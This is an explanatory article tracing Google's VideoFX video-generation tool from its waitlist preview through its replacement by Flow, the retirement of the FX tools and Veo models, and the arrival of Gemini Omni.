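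VideoFX was open only to a small, selected group of users, a protection that Veo 3 soon lacked. Julia Smakman, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told TIME that existing filters were insufficient and that effective prevention required restricting access to the models and passing laws with meaningful safety requirements. Van den Oord and Roman gave safety as one reason for expanding access to Veo 2 slowly. The waitlist limited how many people could misuse VideoFX, but also how many outsiders could test its filters.

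## Who could use VideoFX, and how did Flow replace it?

Google announced who could apply to use VideoFX, and those rules changed little while the site was running. It appears never to have published how many people it admitted.

### The waitlist

Iljic and Yim introduced VideoFX in May 2024 as a "private preview starting in the U.S." People applied through an online form, and Google promised to review submissions on a rolling basis. 9to5Google's *You can try Google Veo* reported that only "trusted testers" would get in. Lifehacker Australia pointed out that Google gave no date for opening the site to everyone.

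Applicants had to link to relevant work. TechRadar's *Google's answer to OpenAI's Sora has landed* took this as a hint that digital artists and filmmakers might get access first, but said nobody outside Google knew the exact criteria. An undated Google Labs waitlist form fits TechRadar's description, though it does not name VideoFX. It required applicants to give their country, say whether they were over 18, and link to a portfolio, website, social media account "or anything else", which almost anyone could have done. By December 2024, Google had admitted at least one non-filmmaker, the software developer Simon Willison.

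When Veo 2 reached VideoFX on 16 December 2024, van den Oord and Roman wrote that Google was expanding the number of users, but gave no figures. Google kept using a waitlist, and TestingCatalog reported that a new one opened that day. According to Tom's Guide's *How to get on the Veo 2 waitlist*, applicants still had to be at least 18 and in the United States. They also had to explain how they planned to use the tool, and Google did not guarantee when it would reply.

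Van den Oord and Roman said Google had been "intentionally measured" in making Veo available, so that it could find and fix problems with the model's quality and safety. When Meyer asked why ImageFX was unavailable in Germany, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company often started experiments "in one or limited markets before expanding more broadly" and that the EU's AI Act was not the reason.

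A small preview helps a developer find faults before they affect millions of people. It also limits computing costs, which are high for video generation. Google did not mention cost, and its announcements do not show how much each consideration mattered.

### Was it a public release?

VideoFX was a public tool with limited access. Google announced it openly, any adult in the United States could apply, and people outside the company used it and published their results, but Google chose who got in. Even in the Veo 2 period, Google labelled the site "Early Access" and invited visitors to sign in for "a sneak peek".

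Reporters at the time mostly treated Veo as unreleased. The Hindu wrote in May 2024 that Veo "has not been publicly released", although a limited number of creators would be able to try it. Thurrott's *Google Announces Veo 2, Imagen 3 Update, and Whisk* dated the first Veo's release to the beginning of December 2024, "and then only in private preview". That date matches Google's preview for businesses, so Thurrott apparently did not count VideoFX as a release.

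Google Labs' ImageFX was already open in more than 100 countries when Google began giving all ImageFX users its latest image model in December 2024. There is no sign that VideoFX ever became that widely available.

### Other ways to use Veo

Google offered the first Veo to businesses on 3 December 2024 through its cloud platform, Vertex AI. This was also a private preview, and companies had to ask their Google Cloud account representative for access. Barkley (2024) said in *Veo and Imagen 3* that customers could generate video from text and also from images, which Google had not offered in VideoFX. The travel company Agoda was already testing this by making pictures of holiday destinations and then animating them.

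The business preview may have given ordinary people easier access to Veo than VideoFX did. Barkley listed Poe, Quora's service for using many AI models, among the products offering Veo. Poe's product lead, Spencer Chan, said it was "enabling millions of users" to make video with the model. Barkley did not say what Poe charged or how many of those users tried Veo.

Google also handled users' data differently in the two previews. Barkley promised that Google would not train its models on cloud customers' data, while Google apparently notified VideoFX users that it was collecting theirs.

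In April 2025 Google made Veo 2 much more widely available to paying customers. Google's *Generate videos in Gemini and Whisk with Veo 2* announced that subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version of its chatbot, would get the model worldwide over the following weeks. Subscribers in more than 60 countries could also use it in Whisk, a Labs tool for combining pictures, to turn a finished image into an eight-second video. Google set a monthly limit on videos in Gemini but did not publish it. On 15 April *Bring your ideas to life* (Lacombe, Fortin and Vernade, 2025) announced that developers could experiment with Veo 2 in Google AI Studio and pay to build it into their own products.

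VideoFX then offered little that people could not buy elsewhere. Gemini subscribers got the same model without applying, and their clips had the same length and resolution. In May 2024, 9to5Google had guessed that Veo might take a year or more to reach Gemini, or VideoFX to open to the public. Veo reached Gemini eleven months later, and Google replaced VideoFX a month after that, apparently without ever opening it to everyone.

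### What Flow changed

Google launched Flow, its "evolution of VideoFX", on 20 May 2025. The two tools shared some leadership; Thomas Iljic of Google Labs co-wrote both launch posts. 9to5Google's *Flow is Google’s new AI video editing suite* called Flow "the next logical step" from VideoFX. The table compares VideoFX with Flow during Flow's first two weeks.

| | VideoFX | Flow, May to June 2025 |
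|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Adults whom Google admitted from a waitlist | Adults with a Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription |
| Countries | United States | United States at launch, more than 70 countries by 3 June |
| Price | No charge announced | Cost of the subscription |
| Monthly limit | None published | 100 generations on Pro, more on Ultra |
| Models | Veo, then Veo 2 | Veo 2 by default, with Veo 3 as an option |
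| Starting material | Text | Text, opening and closing frames, or reference images |
| Longer videos | Storyboard mode | Scenebuilder |
| Camera movement | Described in the prompt | Described in the prompt or set with controls |

Flow's most important new features helped keep characters and places the same from shot to shot. Users could upload or generate pictures of up to three people, objects or places, and Veo would use them as references in different clips. Scenebuilder, the part of Flow for assembling clips, had two ways to continue a story. "Extend" carried on the same action, using the last 24 frames (about one second) of the existing clip as a guide. "Jump to" began a new shot but took context from the last frame, so a character could move to a new setting and keep the same look.

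These features were limited at first. Google warned users that Scenebuilder reset whenever they left a project, although the individual clips were safe. Google added automatic saving on 22 July 2025, according to its list of Flow updates. Reference images were initially available only to Ultra subscribers, and Pro subscribers got them in August.

Veo 3 got most of the attention because of its sound, but at launch it did not support extending a clip, camera controls, reference images, or setting both the first and last frames, so Flow switched to Veo 2 when a user chose one of these. Most of what made Flow a better filmmaking tool than VideoFX therefore ran on the model VideoFX already had. Google could presumably have added some of these controls to VideoFX, but it put them in a paid product.

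Launch-day prices are harder to find than later ones. The software directory skills.sh lists Pro at $19.99 a month and Ultra at $249.99. That entry must date from October 2025 or later because it mentions Veo 3.1. If Pro cost the same in May, each of its 100 monthly generations cost about 20 cents. VideoFX had given Willison four clips for one prompt. A Pro subscriber who wanted four clips per prompt would have used up the monthly allowance after 25 prompts, assuming Google counted each clip as one generation, as it does now.

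The switch from a waitlist to paid subscriptions also changed who could use the tool. People in the United States could get free access through VideoFX's waitlist, but people in the United Kingdom could not. Flow required payment, and within two weeks of its launch Google had expanded it to more countries, including the United Kingdom. The expanded list still included no member state of the European Union, and Flow accepted prompts only in English.

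### What happened to VideoFX users and their clips?

Google moved VideoFX users' old clips to "My library", which they could open from their Flow profile menu, provided they had kept history switched on. Google gave no exact closing date for VideoFX in its Flow announcement or help page. However, the help page, which includes an update dated 3 June 2025, refers to each "previous early access user of VideoFX", which suggests that VideoFX had already closed by then. If so, it closed within about two weeks of Flow's launch, but it could have stayed open a little longer for some users.

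Google did not mention free access to Flow for people it had admitted to VideoFX. According to the help page, Flow was "available exclusively" to subscribers, so former testers who did not subscribe presumably could no longer make new clips. It is unclear whether they could still open the library. Google gave some filmmakers access to Flow before launch and used their suggestions in designing it, but did not say whether they had come from the VideoFX waitlist.

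Google gave much clearer notice when it closed Whisk the following year. On 12 March 2026, Google's *Whisk is moving to Flow on April 30, 2026* (2026) gave users seven weeks' notice of the closure and promised them an email and a notice inside the tool. Users could download their work or move it to Flow. Google would permanently delete anything left in Whisk after 30 April, and people in countries without Flow could not transfer their work.

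### The end of the FX tools

Google closed Whisk as part of a larger merger. Google's *New ways to create and refine content in Flow* announced in February 2026 that the best features of Whisk and ImageFX would move into Flow, and that users could transfer their projects starting in March. By then, Flow users had made more than 1.5 billion images and videos. This figure doesn't show how much more video people made once the waitlist was gone, because it combines images with videos and Google has never published an equivalent figure for VideoFX.

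The redesigned Flow could also add or remove objects in a video. Google had advertised this kind of editing for the first Veo but not for VideoFX.

Veo 2, the last model that VideoFX ran, disappeared from Flow at about the same time. Google had said in October 2025 that it would keep Veo 2 available for longer, but on 2 March 2026 it announced the model's deprecation, or planned withdrawal. Google no longer lists Veo 2 among Flow's models. The old website no longer hosts any of the FX tools. Google now uses the site only for Project Genie, which generates interactive worlds and is open to Ultra subscribers.

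### Gemini Omni and what remains of Veo

On 19 May 2026, almost exactly a year after Flow's launch, Google introduced a new kind of video model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI agents and video generation* (2026). The model, Gemini Omni, accepts any combination of text, images, audio and video, and lets users edit the result by asking for changes in conversation, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*. Google released the first version, Gemini Omni Flash, to paying subscribers in the Gemini app and Flow, and to YouTube Shorts users for free. Google says on its *Gemini Omni* product page that Omni "will replace Veo in the Gemini app".

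Google has improved Omni quickly. In August 2026, it gave Flow users a version of Omni with 4K export and cheap 360p drafts (Google, 2026). Keverenge (2026), in *Google Flow just got much better at turning ideas into finished videos*, reported that this version could use up to ten seconds of a clip to extend it, instead of only the final second. Version 1.2 followed on 5 November. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reported that it could make 15-second clips, up from ten, and Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced a 30% price cut.

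Veo now has only a small place in Flow. Google withdrew Veo's tool for extending clips on 5 November 2026 and set 5 December as the retirement date for Veo 3.1 Fast and Veo 3.1 Quality, leaving Veo 3.1 Lite, the cheapest version, alongside Omni. Google still uses the Veo name on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page, which includes Veo in its menu of specialized models.

People no longer need to pay to try Flow. Google now gives everyone 50 credits a day, although another Google help page still lists a subscription as a requirement. For non-subscribers, an eight-second 720p clip from Veo 3.1 Lite uses 10 credits, so the daily allowance covers five clips matching VideoFX's in length and resolution. The same clip from Omni uses 24 credits, so the allowance covers two a day. Non-subscribers may be unable to generate video during peak hours, roughly 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. UTC.

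Serious users still need a subscription. Google cut the price of Ultra, the top plan, from $250 to $200 a month in May 2026 and added a $100 version, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). Pro subscribers receive 1,000 extra credits a month, and the two Ultra plans come with 10,000 and 25,000.
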